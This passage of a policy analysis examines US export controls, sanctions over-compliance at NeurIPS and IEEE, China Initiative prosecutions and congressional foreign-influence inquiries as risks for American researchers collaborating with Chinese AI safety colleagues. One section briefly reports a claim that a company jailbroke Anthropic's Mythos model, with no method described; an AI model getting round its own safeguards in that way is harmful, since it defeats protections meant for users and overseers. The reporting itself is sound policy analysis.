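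The obstacle is much greater for Chinese testers. China is not in the Australia Group, and the State Department's policy is to refuse licences to export military technology to China. An American laboratory that wanted to run its most sensitive biological tests with a partner in Shanghai could not expect to solve the problem by applying for a licence early.

The American testers also have to consider the rule on support. They might worry that asking a model to describe how to modify a pathogen counts as assisting in the design of a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues think this reading would be wrong, because good-faith testing is meant to prevent weapons. But BIS had not said so explicitly, and they warn that the uncertainty could discourage lawful research.

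This is the best legal support for the fears that Labenz reported, though it applies to a small part of safety research. It has little to do with hostility to China, since the same rules can apply to a Canadian in San Francisco. The exemption that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for approved organisations would not help Chinese partners much, because it might be limited to foreigners from low-risk countries.

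American and Chinese experts can still do some useful work on biological risk by discussing published methods and agreeing on which abilities should stop a model's release. Each side can then run its own secret tests at home. But they would have to trust each other's reports of the results, which joint testing is supposed to make unnecessary.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government can quickly restrict a model that had been free to use. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from using them. It could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone.

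An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had found a way around the model's safeguards. Officials had asked Anthropic to hold back the models and acted when it refused. Anthropic considered the vulnerability minor. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) identifies the other company as Amazon and adds that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

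The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS tell a company privately, without first consulting the public, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. BIS had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

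According to Harvard Law Review, the letter required a licence both for sending the models abroad and for the "release of the model" to a foreign national. These are the two ordinary forms of export, but the wording leaves unclear whether someone who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. Lutnick's later conduct makes it fairly clear that the Commerce Department treated access as something it could license. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes him as writing, when he relaxed the order in late June, that safeguards were in place to let some trusted partners "access" Mythos 5.

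The legal basis for this is weak. BIS said in 2016 that merely being able to access technology does not count as a release, because nothing has been revealed. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. People who use Fable over the internet never see its weights or source code. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which needs only the model's answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would be enough, because giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it.

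The letter applied to all foreign nationals, although the rule it cited concerns military-intelligence users in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia. The department also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, which may be a better legal basis. Harvard Law Review suggests Anthropic could have argued that the software was already widely available to the public. That argument seems doubtful because customers could use the models but not download them.

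In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's position more plausible for some of the models' outputs. If a model writes instructions for a controlled cyber weapon, the answer may itself be controlled technology. This could justify blocking particular answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards did not work.

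The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying the models no longer needed a licence, including for a "deemed export". According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had promised to work with the government on security standards and to report malicious activity, and the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

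For 18 days, an American safety group could not have used these models in a joint test with a Chinese colleague, or even with a British one. The order did not forbid anyone to discuss published research or write a paper. It is good evidence that the rules for access to American models can change overnight, but much weaker evidence that officials would stretch export law to punish people over a workshop.

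### Proposed changes to the law

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' use of controlled American technology over the internet. It had not become law when Rozenshtein wrote in June. The House vote suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such use, which makes the order against Anthropic harder to defend.

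Other bills would affect universities more directly. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both chambers in September 2025, would stop universities from using federal money for fundamental research with certain foreign organisations. According to Mayer Brown, these include any Chinese university that does work supporting national defence. The EAR leave most such research free, but the bill would restrict it through funding. The Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of May 2026 is similar, and neither bill would restrict privately funded work.

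Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would go much further by banning trade with China in AI technology and prohibiting Americans from doing AI research there or with a range of Chinese organisations. It could make a safety project illegal because of who took part, even if nobody shared anything sensitive. The bill did not become law in 2025, and it was not among the measures that the law firm Mayer Brown told universities to watch in March 2026.

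These proposals give researchers some reason to hesitate over multi-year projects, since a partnership that is lawful now may lose its funding or become illegal before it ends. They are not a good reason to refuse a single talk or a short paper on public work, which current export law does not restrict.

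## Institutions that went further than the law

Researchers who publish openly with Chinese colleagues depend on conferences and journals, whose organisers must work out for themselves what American law requires. Two large scientific organisations based in the United States have misread the law and shut out Chinese researchers it did not exclude. In 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes many leading journals in computing and electronics, barred employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers. In March 2026 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS announced that it would refuse papers from a wide range of Chinese companies.

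### The NeurIPS handbook

A nonprofit foundation in California runs NeurIPS. Chinese researchers are central to the conference. In 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis that The Wire China cited.

On 23 March 2026 the foundation released its handbook for that year's authors and reviewers. The handbook said the foundation could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people who represented sanctioned organisations. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that this was the first time the conference had explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reported that the handbook linked to a search tool from OFAC,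 the Treasury's sanctions office.

The tool searches the strict SDN List and several milder lists. One covers Chinese companies that the US government links to China's military or surveillance industries. That list bars Americans from trading the companies' shares, but not from reviewing their research papers.

An author who looked up SenseTime or Megvii, two Chinese companies known for facial recognition, would have found a match and concluded that the company's researchers could not submit. The same was true of the chipmaker SMIC and Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, according to Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The ban also appeared to cover collaborators, so an American professor might have been unable to submit a paper written with a SenseTime engineer.

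The handbook's implications for universities were less clear. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) named Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University among the institutions under US sanctions. Both are on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which the Treasury's tool does not search, so their researchers could probably still have submitted. But the foundation had referred to "sanctions and trade restrictions" in general, so a professor at Beihang could reasonably have felt excluded.

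### The reversal

NeurIPS apologised on 27 March, four days after it released the handbook. It replaced the link with one to the SDN List and clarified its policy. In a statement, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a "miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and our legal team", took responsibility for the error and said it had never meant to restrict anyone beyond what the law required. NeurIPS did not explain in the statement what the lawyers had advised or who had chosen the link.

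The explanation is plausible. The conference's earlier restrictions had applied only to the SDN List, as Baptista reported for Reuters, and NeurIPS cited no change in the law that required broader ones. If the organisers had meant to exclude Huawei, they would probably have defended the decision for longer than four days. Still, the foundation had chosen that year to spell out its sanctions policy in the handbook, which suggests that someone there had become more careful about sanctions.

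Protests probably sped up the correction. The China Computer Federation objected on 25 March, and the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), China's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced its own measures a few hours before the apology. But NeurIPS had already posted a vague first response on 26 March, so it was apparently reconsidering before CAST acted.

### Doubts about the corrected rule

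Even the corrected policy may go further than the law. According to NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the law prohibits the conference from reviewing, editing or publishing papers for anyone on the SDN List. But NeurIPS also refuses papers from anyone it reasonably believes to be "affiliated with" a listed person or organisation.

An earlier dispute casts some doubt on that reading. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission to edit papers from countries under US embargo, so IEEE's journals could continue to review and copy-edit papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. The reversal does not settle the matter, because it concerned authors in embargoed countries, not people on the SDN List. But sanctions law also protects trade in existing written works, and a finished manuscript is arguably such a work.

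The term "affiliated" is also loose. The Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if people or organisations on the SDN List own at least half of it, but "affiliated" in its ordinary sense could describe a visiting lecturer at a listed institution. The policy wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury. The error is harmless, but it may mean that no sanctions lawyer checked the text closely.

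Yasser Roudi of King's College London thought the organisers should have told researchers whether they had asked OFAC for exemptions or waivers. An answer from OFAC could have settled whether peer review is a prohibited service. It would also have helped smaller conferences that copy the policies of larger ones.

For most Chinese researchers, these doubts matter little. The corrected policy leaves Huawei, SenseTime and the universities on the Entity List free to submit.

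### The Chinese boycott

The China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit papers to NeurIPS or work for it. CAST's measures were more limited than some headlines suggested. According to its *Statement* (2026), CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and redirected the money to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". It also stopped counting papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements in applications for its own project funding.

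CAST said it would still recognise the papers' academic influence if Chinese scholarly societies had evaluated them fairly. The Star wrongly reported that CAST would no longer recognise them at all. A scientist whose salary and grants came from elsewhere lost nothing directly.

Some researchers also refused to review papers for NeurIPS, which relies on unpaid volunteers and received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025. According to an AI-written summary of Caixin's report, two Tencent researchers turned down senior roles, and a University of Illinois professor declined to review for the first time since 2020. The summary wrongly puts Huawei on the SDN List, so its other details may also be unreliable. The Transmitter, a more reliable source, reports that Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore announced on 26 March that she would not referee that year. She had no connection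 to any listed institution but thought the policy absurd. After the apology she welcomed the clarification, but still disliked academic publishing being "subject to unilateral U.S. control".

CAST did not back down after the apology. In April a researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China he was still unsure whether to submit. A Chinese scientist who had helped oversee reviewing at earlier conferences said many of his peers had decided against it because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" in China and harm their careers.

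This too is a chilling effect, but these researchers feared people in China. Chinese organisations began discouraging lawful contact because of an American institution's mistake, and continued after the institution had corrected it. An American who noticed fewer Chinese authors at NeurIPS in December could easily have blamed US sanctions, although by then the sanctions policy excluded very few of them.

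The episode also strengthened calls for independence from American institutions. CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the events more competitive, according to a scientist involved in one. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that Chinese researchers could not always tie their destiny "to rules formulated by others". Some Western scientists wanted to move the conference or its foundation out of the United States. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who called the original policy "pointless and self-destructive", described such a move as "the natural solution to a lot of problems".

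### Turnout in December 2026

The conference grew despite the boycott. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026), which appeared in the conference's opening days, reports that NeurIPS accepted 7,896 papers for its main programme, 49% more than the 5,290 given in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). That total also made NeurIPS larger than the two other major machine-learning conferences. Sokolov and Kogan put attendance at about 35,000 across Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. In August, NeurIPS (2026) had announced 477 workshop proposals, "a significant increase" on the year before.

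Chinese scientists also remained visible at NeurIPS 2026, whose organising committee included staff of Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. In *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), NetEase celebrated Liu Tie-Yan as the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China.

These totals rule out a complete boycott but not a partial one. To take an invented figure, suppose Chinese institutions had produced a third of the accepted papers in 2025, or about 1,760. If all of them had stayed away in 2026, everyone else would have had to more than double their output to reach 7,896, which is hard to believe. But if only one Chinese author in five had stayed away, the total would have been about 7% lower than otherwise, a reduction that could easily go unnoticed amid 49% growth.

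Accepted papers are also an imperfect measure of interest, because the organisers decide how many to accept, and in 2026 they had three venues to fill. A count of submissions by country would be much better evidence. Researchers who needed CAST's money to travel or its approval for a grant were probably the most likely to stay away. They may include many junior researchers, whose absence would be hard to notice at a conference with a prominent Chinese speaker.

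### IEEE and Huawei

In May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List. IEEE then told its journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer review papers or handle them as editors. Huawei employees could still submit papers, attend conferences and remain members.

IEEE was worried about activities that were not open to the public, such as peer review. If an unpublished manuscript contained technology covered by the EAR, giving it to a reviewer employed by Huawei could count as an export to a listed company. The EAR already exempted manuscripts that authors send out for review before publication, but IEEE may have been unsure whether the exemption covered a journal that passed a manuscript on to a reviewer at a listed company.

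The instruction leaked at the end of May and caused an outcry in China, where a professor at Peking University resigned from IEEE editorial boards. Within a week IEEE let Huawei employees review and edit again. IEEE said that the Commerce Department had clarified how the restrictions applied to publishing, and that IEEE had only wanted to protect its members and volunteers from legal risk. The Star credits Chinese academics, whose opposition it says "forced" IEEE to retreat. Both accounts can be true, since the protest gave IEEE a strong reason to want a quick answer and the department supplied one.

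### Two ways of going too far

| | IEEE, 2019 | NeurIPS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law restricted | Sending Huawei items covered by the EAR | Services to people and organisations on the SDN List |
| What the institution barred | Huawei employees as reviewers and editors | Papers from organisations on several Treasury lists |
| Apparent reason | Deliberate caution about legal risk | A mistake between the organisers and their lawyers |
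| Who corrected it | IEEE, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules | NeurIPS, during protests |
| How long it lasted | Less than a week after the leak | Four days |

IEEE is the clearer case of over-compliance because it was unsure of the law and chose to exclude people until it had an answer. If the NeurIPS organisers' account is right, they published the wrong link by mistake, not out of caution. The effect on a Huawei researcher would have been much the same, but IEEE needed an official interpretation of the rules, while NeurIPS needed someone who understood sanctions law to read its handbook before release.

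Neither institution appears to have acted because an official had threatened it. IEEE feared breaking the law, whereas the safety organisations that Labenz described fear that the government might punish them even for lawful work. The two cases therefore support the claim that unclear rules make institutions exclude people unnecessarily, but they are much weaker evidence that fear of retaliation does so.

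The direct damage was small in both cases. NeurIPS papers were due in May, so the foundation withdrew its policy weeks before it could have rejected anyone's work. Huawei's reviewers were excluded briefly, and its authors were never excluded. At NeurIPS, the Chinese response did more damage than the policy itself and lasted for months.

Neither bar was aimed at AI safety research. NeurIPS publishes some safety papers among thousands on other subjects, and the March policy would have covered a SenseTime engineer's paper on detecting deception in models just as it covered papers on other topics. Neither institution had to decide whether to share unpublished tests with a Chinese partner.

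These reversals don't show that over-compliance is usually corrected within a week. The two cases are known because thousands of researchers could read the policies, see that they were excluded and complain together. IEEE was also large enough to get a prompt answer from the Commerce Department. A small nonprofit that turns down a joint project on its lawyer's advice may tell only the researcher who proposed it, and if it gives no reason, the researcher cannot point out that the law allowed the work.

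## What retaliation could consist of, and how often it has happened

An American who works with Chinese colleagues could in principle face anything from a prison sentence to a hostile letter from a senator. The people who can impose these penalties need very different amounts of proof:

| Penalty | Who can impose it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | Federal prosecutors and a court | Probable cause to bring a charge, guilt beyond reasonable doubt to convict |
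| Inquiry or subpoena | An agency such as BIS, or a congressional committee | That the request is relevant to its work |
| Loss of a grant, contract or tax-exempt status | The funding agency or the tax authorities | Usually a breach of the rules, though an agency can simply decline to renew a grant |
| Visa or border trouble | Consular and border officers | Very little, especially if the traveller is a foreigner |
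| Loss of a security clearance | The agency that grants it | A doubt about the person's reliability or loyalties |
| Demand to register as a foreign agent | The Justice Department | Political work on behalf of someone abroad |
| Congressional letter or public accusation | Any member of Congress | Nothing |
| Discipline at work | The employer | A breach of its own rules, or sometimes only a concern |

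### Why an inquiry can be more frightening than a trial

A scientist who has followed the rules will probably win in court, but is much less protected against the other penalties. A committee can demand a nonprofit's emails without accusing it of anything, and a consular officer can leave a visa application undecided for months. Often nobody ever announces that the nonprofit or the traveller did nothing wrong.

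Officials who start an inquiry also risk little if they find nothing. The House Ways and Means Committee (2026) made this point in a July letter about subpoenas, citing a Supreme Court ruling that a congressional inquiry's legitimacy is not "defined by what it produces".

Enforcement may be moving further in this direction. In *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, Samson (2026) reports that Clay Zhu, a California lawyer, thinks the authorities have turned from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which he considers less visible but more effective. If Zhu is right, counting prosecutions misses much of what researchers fear.

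### The arrest of Xiaoxing Xi

The case of Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, is the closest to what safety researchers fear. In May 2015 federal agents arrested Xi at home, and prosecutors accused him of sending restricted technology information to China. They dropped the charges four months later, when it turned out they had misinterpreted the evidence.

By then, according to Physics Today, Temple had barred Xi from campus and from talking to his students, and had transferred his grants to other researchers. His research group had shrunk from 15 people to three by 2019.

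Xi sued in 2017, alleging that FBI agents had made false statements about him and that the government had unlawfully monitored his communications. A court dismissed his damages claims in 2021, but an appeals court revived some of them two years later. The case was still ongoing in November 2023, eight and a half years after his arrest, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Xi v. Haugen*.

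The lawsuit also concerns surveillance under a US law that lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without showing probable cause. This often picks up messages from Americans who write to them. An American safety researcher who emails colleagues in Beijing about a joint project could have their messages collected without being a suspect.

Prosecutors abandoned three cases against Chinese American scientists within ten months, including Xi's, according to *Xi v. United States*, a page by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represents him. The other two cases were against Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist in Ohio, and two biologists at the drug company Eli Lilly.

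### The China Initiative

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in 2018 to counter economic espionage and ended it in 2022. The exact number of cases is hard to establish, partly because the department changed its own list. In November 2021 it removed at least 20 cases and added about four, according to *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* by the advocacy group APA Justice. Several of the deleted cases had ended in dismissal or acquittal.

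The available counts of scientists are nevertheless fairly close. APA Justice listed 24 academics and government scientists among the defendants, nine of whom had already won acquittals or dismissals. Law360's *'Overheated'*, a 2021 legal news investigation, found that nearly two dozen academics had been charged, overwhelmingly over paperwork errors or alleged false statements. More of the cases had ended in dismissal than conviction.

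Cases outside universities came closer to the programme's stated purpose. By September 2021, prosecutors had obtained four convictions or guilty pleas in 16 cases involving economic espionage or trade secret theft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021).

Three scientists had very different results:

- **Gang Chen**, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, faced up to 20 years in prison for allegedly hiding Chinese ties in grant applications. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped the case after acknowledging that he had not been obliged to disclose them, according to Scientific American's *The Controversial China Initiative Is Ending, and Researchers Are Relieved*. Chen called the 371 days between his arrest and the end of the case "a living hell", as Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*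 (2022) reported.
- **Anming Hu** of the University of Tennessee won an acquittal in 2021.
- **Mingqing Xiao**, a mathematician at Southern Illinois University, got a year's probation and a $600 fine for leaving a Chinese bank account off his tax returns. The jury acquitted him of lying to a funding agency about his ties to a Chinese university, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics.

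Some defendants had broken the law. AIP also describes a Texas A&M professor who accepted a 13-month sentence, which he had already served after his arrest. He agreed to repay an $86,876 grant and pay a $20,000 fine. The university had fired him in 2020, long before the case ended.

Defendants could lose as much liberty in a dropped case as they would have if convicted. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped several visa-fraud cases against Chinese researchers shortly before trial. According to VOA's *US dismisses visa fraud charges against Chinese scientists*, a Justice Department official explained that most of the sentences would have been a year or less and that the defendants had already spent that long in jail or on restrictive bail.

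These cases are an imperfect guide to the risk in AI safety. Prosecutors mostly accused academics of hiding a Chinese job, grant or affiliation, while an organisation that announces its Beijing workshop on its website is open about the connection. Chen's case is more worrying because the prosecutors were wrong about what he had to disclose, and even a careful researcher cannot entirely prevent that kind of mistake.

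After 2022 the Justice Department gave its National Security Division a larger part in deciding whether to prosecute academics. Members of Congress later tried to revive the China Initiative through a 2026 spending bill, but lawmakers removed the provision after 82 civil rights organisations opposed it.

### Warnings and investigations since 2025

In August 2025 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the FBI and other agencies published advice for universities. They called international collaboration a "cornerstone of academic excellence". But they warned that anyone who helped with the unauthorised transfer of sensitive research, "wittingly or unwittingly", could face consequences including fines, prison, damage to professional credibility and disqualification from future research.

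Some of the advice, such as deciding before a trip what to discuss and wiping sensitive files from laptops, is sensible for an AI safety group. Other parts are so broad that they could make ordinary academic life look suspicious. The warning signs in Export Compliance Daily's *US Warns of Rising Export Control Risks for Academia, Researchers* include unsolicited offers of paid conference engagements and researchers who work odd hours. A nervous university lawyer could use them to object to almost any trip to China. The agencies published this advice a day after Trump said he planned to admit 600,000 Chinese students, so scientists were hearing very different messages at once.

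By June 2026, the defence lawyer Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, had described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Seth (2026) reports in *'China Initiative 2.0'* that many of the people Fisher mentioned had had their homes searched or been stopped at the border, but that most of the investigations had not led to charges. Fisher gave no figures, and a lawyer who defends such people will hear about many of them, but he is also well placed to notice a change.

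The known prosecutions of this period mostly concern biology. Youhuang Xiang, a research scholar at Indiana University, spent four months in detention before pleading guilty in April 2026 to smuggling bacterial samples, and the government then deported him. The Justice Department charged three Chinese scholars at the University of Michigan over concealed biological materials related to roundworms. These cases are relevant to biosecurity researchers who mail samples across borders, but they provide very little evidence about the risk of discussing AI models.

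A death at the same university has added to the fear. Danhao Wang, a Chinese semiconductor researcher, died in March 2026 after a fall in a campus building. Wang had spoken with federal investigators shortly before, according to CBS News' *Investigation underway after Chinese researcher at University of Michigan found dead*. Chinese officials blamed "hostile questioning", according to *University of Michigan researcher's death draws scrutiny, diplomatic tension with China* (Dailey, 2026). The Justice Department did not answer a request to confirm that investigators had questioned Wang. It is not known what Wang and the investigators discussed or whether it had anything to do with the death.

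### Visas, grants and employers

Visa trouble is the easiest penalty to impose and the hardest to recognise, because bureaucracy can also delay visas for people who are not under suspicion. At least 20 Chinese scientists missed a large American physics meeting in 2019 because their visas came too late. A Chinese physicist who had worked in the United States for many years waited months for permission to return.

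Employers sometimes act before the government does. In 2019 a Texas university warned one of its physicists about the financial and reputational risks of a conference he planned to cochair in China. The host university was on a Commerce Department list, and the other chair belonged to a Chinese programme for recruiting scientists abroad. The physicist, an American who is not of Chinese descent, went ahead and had suffered no consequences by that November. In another case, an institution rejected a similar trip by one of its scientists, who had Energy Department funding, to avoid having to ask the department for approval.

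Congress can put grants at risk by writing to the agencies that award them. Around the beginning of 2026, two senior Republicans asked NASA and the FBI for records about research ties to China. They cited a Stanford professor who had done research funded by the Energy Department while holding a post at a Chinese academy on the Entity List. New Kerala's *US Lawmakers Demand NASA, FBI Probe into China-Linked Research Grants* describes the demand but no penalty. This pressure matters less to AI safety nonprofits funded by private donations than to professors with federal grants.

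Career advice from 80,000 Hours says that close contact with Chinese nationals could cause problems with security clearances. This may be right, since agencies resolve doubts against the applicant. But agencies don't announce whom they have refused, so there is almost no public record from which outsiders could tell how often this happens.

### Accusations of foreign influence

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign government, organisation or individual to register with the Justice Department. An agent must act at the foreign party's request or under its direction, so knowing foreigners is not enough. The law exempts purely academic and scientific work, but that exemption does not cover the lobbying that many safety groups do alongside their research.

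Senator Ted Cruz has already accused one AI governance organisation of failing to register as a foreign agent. In November 2024 he asked the Justice Department about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that had co-hosted a San Francisco conference on AI safety with the UK's AI Safety Institute. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) adds that GovAI had lobbied officials, commented on proposed policies and spoken at a Senate forum.

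GovAI said it was aware of the request, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024). The letter is also listed in *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*, by the legal centre ICNL, with no result recorded. Cruz's complaint was about European influence, not China, but it shows that a senator can treat an ordinary safety conference, held with a close American ally, as a possible crime.

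Groups that run exchanges with China have received more searching demands. The House Select Committee on China told the Heartland China Association that it might be an unregistered foreign agent. The committee asked for information on all the association's programmes with Chinese organisations, its agreements with Chinese partners, its foreign funding and its communications with certain US officials. A similar letter could damage a Track II dialogue even if the organisers had broken no law, because Chinese participants who had spoken in confidence would worry about who might read the records.

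Many inquiries of this kind lapse. In 2018 a House committee asked whether four American environmental groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council and the World Resources Institute, should have registered as foreign agents. The investigation ended the next year because Democrats had taken control of the committee. This is reassuring for a group that can wait for an election, but other members of Congress later revived the accusations against environmental groups in letters.

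### The Sanders panel

A public discussion of AI risk led to the closest known thing to retaliation for talking to Chinese safety researchers. On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted Tegmark and Krueger on Capitol Hill with two Chinese experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. According to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue said the two countries should look for "safe zones" of mutual interest and suggested joint work on safety standards. The discussion raised no export-control question because it was public.

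Bessent objected that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Domino Theory's *Report alleges Chinese influence behind the AI data center pushback*. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading American and Chinese scientists could do the same, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI.

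In May Sam Lyman, a former adviser to Bessent, published a report for the Bitcoin Policy Institute alleging a foreign campaign against American data centres. On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to open a criminal investigation into the alleged campaign, and he mentioned the Sanders panel in his letter. Cotton (2026) called the panel's two Chinese speakers "Chinese government affiliates" and described Tsinghua as central to China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its military.

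Cotton did not name the American speakers or allege that anyone had paid for the panel. Much of his letter is about Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai who has funded left-wing groups, and about charitable money for campaigns against data centres. The Bitcoin Policy Institute names a Swiss billionaire and a British billionaire's foundation among the sources of that money, so even this part of the case is not mainly about China. But Cotton's description of Tsinghua would apply equally to IDAIS, which two Tsinghua professors helped found, and to the Brookings dialogue. American participants in either could reasonably wonder whether a future letter would mention them.

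On 21 July six House members sent the department a broader request, asking whether organisations that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). A safety group that worked with Chinese colleagues and publicly criticised the chip controls would fit that description better than one that kept quiet about them. The members had some reason for concern, since OpenAI had reported in June that influence operations linked to China were targeting American debates about AI, but their question also covers groups with no connection to those operations.

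Other inquiries into Singham's network show that a letter can lead to subpoenas within months. The Ways and Means Committee wrote to two of the groups in February 2026, asking about their funding and foreign connections. In July it subpoenaed them and a third group after none had handed over the requested documents, although it did not specifically accuse them of breaking the law, according to Common Dreams. A grand jury was also investigating Singham's funding by late June, according to *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation* (Crozier, 2026). In September two House committee chairmen urged the tax authorities to examine nonprofits that opposed data centres, according to *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026).

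None of these groups is known for AI safety work, and the committee was interested in their funding. An AI safety nonprofit that has American donors and publishes its financial accounts would be a much less attractive target. One that received Chinese money, even for travel, would run a larger risk.

### Pressure on AI companies

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 weakens one reason not to worry about retaliation, the belief that officials would never use export controls suddenly and on doubtful legal grounds against an American organisation. The order was unrelated to Chinese researchers.

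Collin Burns's removal as director of CAISI is closer to what individual researchers fear, because he lost the job over his past work for Anthropic and nobody had to prove misconduct. An official who disliked a candidate's Chinese contacts could use the same power, although that is an inference from one case, which involved ties to an American company.

Anthropic could negotiate directly with the Commerce Secretary and had customers who did not want to lose its services. A nonprofit with ten employees has neither advantage, but it would also matter much less to officials, which is probably its best protection.

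Congress has questioned companies about their use of Chinese AI. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* describes letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the resulting report on 20 November. It recommends developing American alternatives, tracking the use of Chinese models and punishing the illicit copying of American ones, and none of the recommendations' headings mentions research exchange. Congress can evidently grow more suspicious of Chinese AI without targeting safety researchers.

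### How far the fear outruns the record

No AI safety organisation appears to have faced charges, lost funding or lost its tax-exempt status because of contact with Chinese researchers. The closest case is Cotton's letter, which does not seem to have led to any penalty against the American speakers. There may have been inquiries that were never made public, but seven years of public dialogues, joint statements and visits have apparently not led to any well-known case of punishment.

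This clean record is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the field is so small. If, to use invented figures, 20 American groups had each worked with Chinese colleagues for seven years, they would have 140 years of activity between them. With a 1% annual chance of an inquiry per group, there would still be a 24% chance that none had faced one. With a 0.1% annual chance, that would rise to 87%. The clean record therefore favours the lower figure but does not rule out the higher one. The difference matters because the nonprofit in the earlier example would cancel its workshop at 1% and hold it at 0.1%.

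The past may also be a poor guide to the present, because hardly anyone in Congress was thinking about AI safety for most of those seven years. Three of the letters most directly relevant to AI groups are from the past two years, and two of those are from the summer of 2026.

A few cases can deter many people, and officials have sometimes intended this. Former Justice Department officials said the China Initiative prosecutions were meant to deter academics from hiding their ties to China, according to CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*. But a scientist who reads that Gang Chen faced 20 years in prison over ties he had no duty to disclose may well decide that having no ties is safer.

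That reaction is understandable but often out of proportion. The prosecutions show that mistakes happen and can ruin a career, but not that an American who gives a public talk in Beijing, takes no Chinese money and reports the trip to an employer runs a serious risk of arrest. The most likely penalty for such a person is an unpleasant letter or a delay at the airport, and even those seem rare. A secret joint project on hacking tools, however, would raise real legal questions as well as political ones.

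### Who is most exposed

The risk differs greatly between people, so an average can mislead. The Texas physicist ignored his university's warning about a conference at a listed institution and faced no consequences, while Xi lost most of his research group over an accusation that prosecutors withdrew. Two cases prove little, but Chen, Hu, Xiao and the scientists in the abandoned cases of 2014 and 2015 were, like Xi, of Chinese descent. Telling every employee of a safety group that the risk is tiny may therefore be bad advice for those who are Chinese American.

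Foreign nationals can lose more than Americans, and faster. An American stopped at the border will eventually get home, but a Chinese researcher on a visa who is refused entry may lose a job, a home and years of work. The government can also deport a visa holder who pleads guilty to a fairly minor offence. Someone who expects months in detention before a trial has a strong reason to plead guilty even if the evidence is weak.

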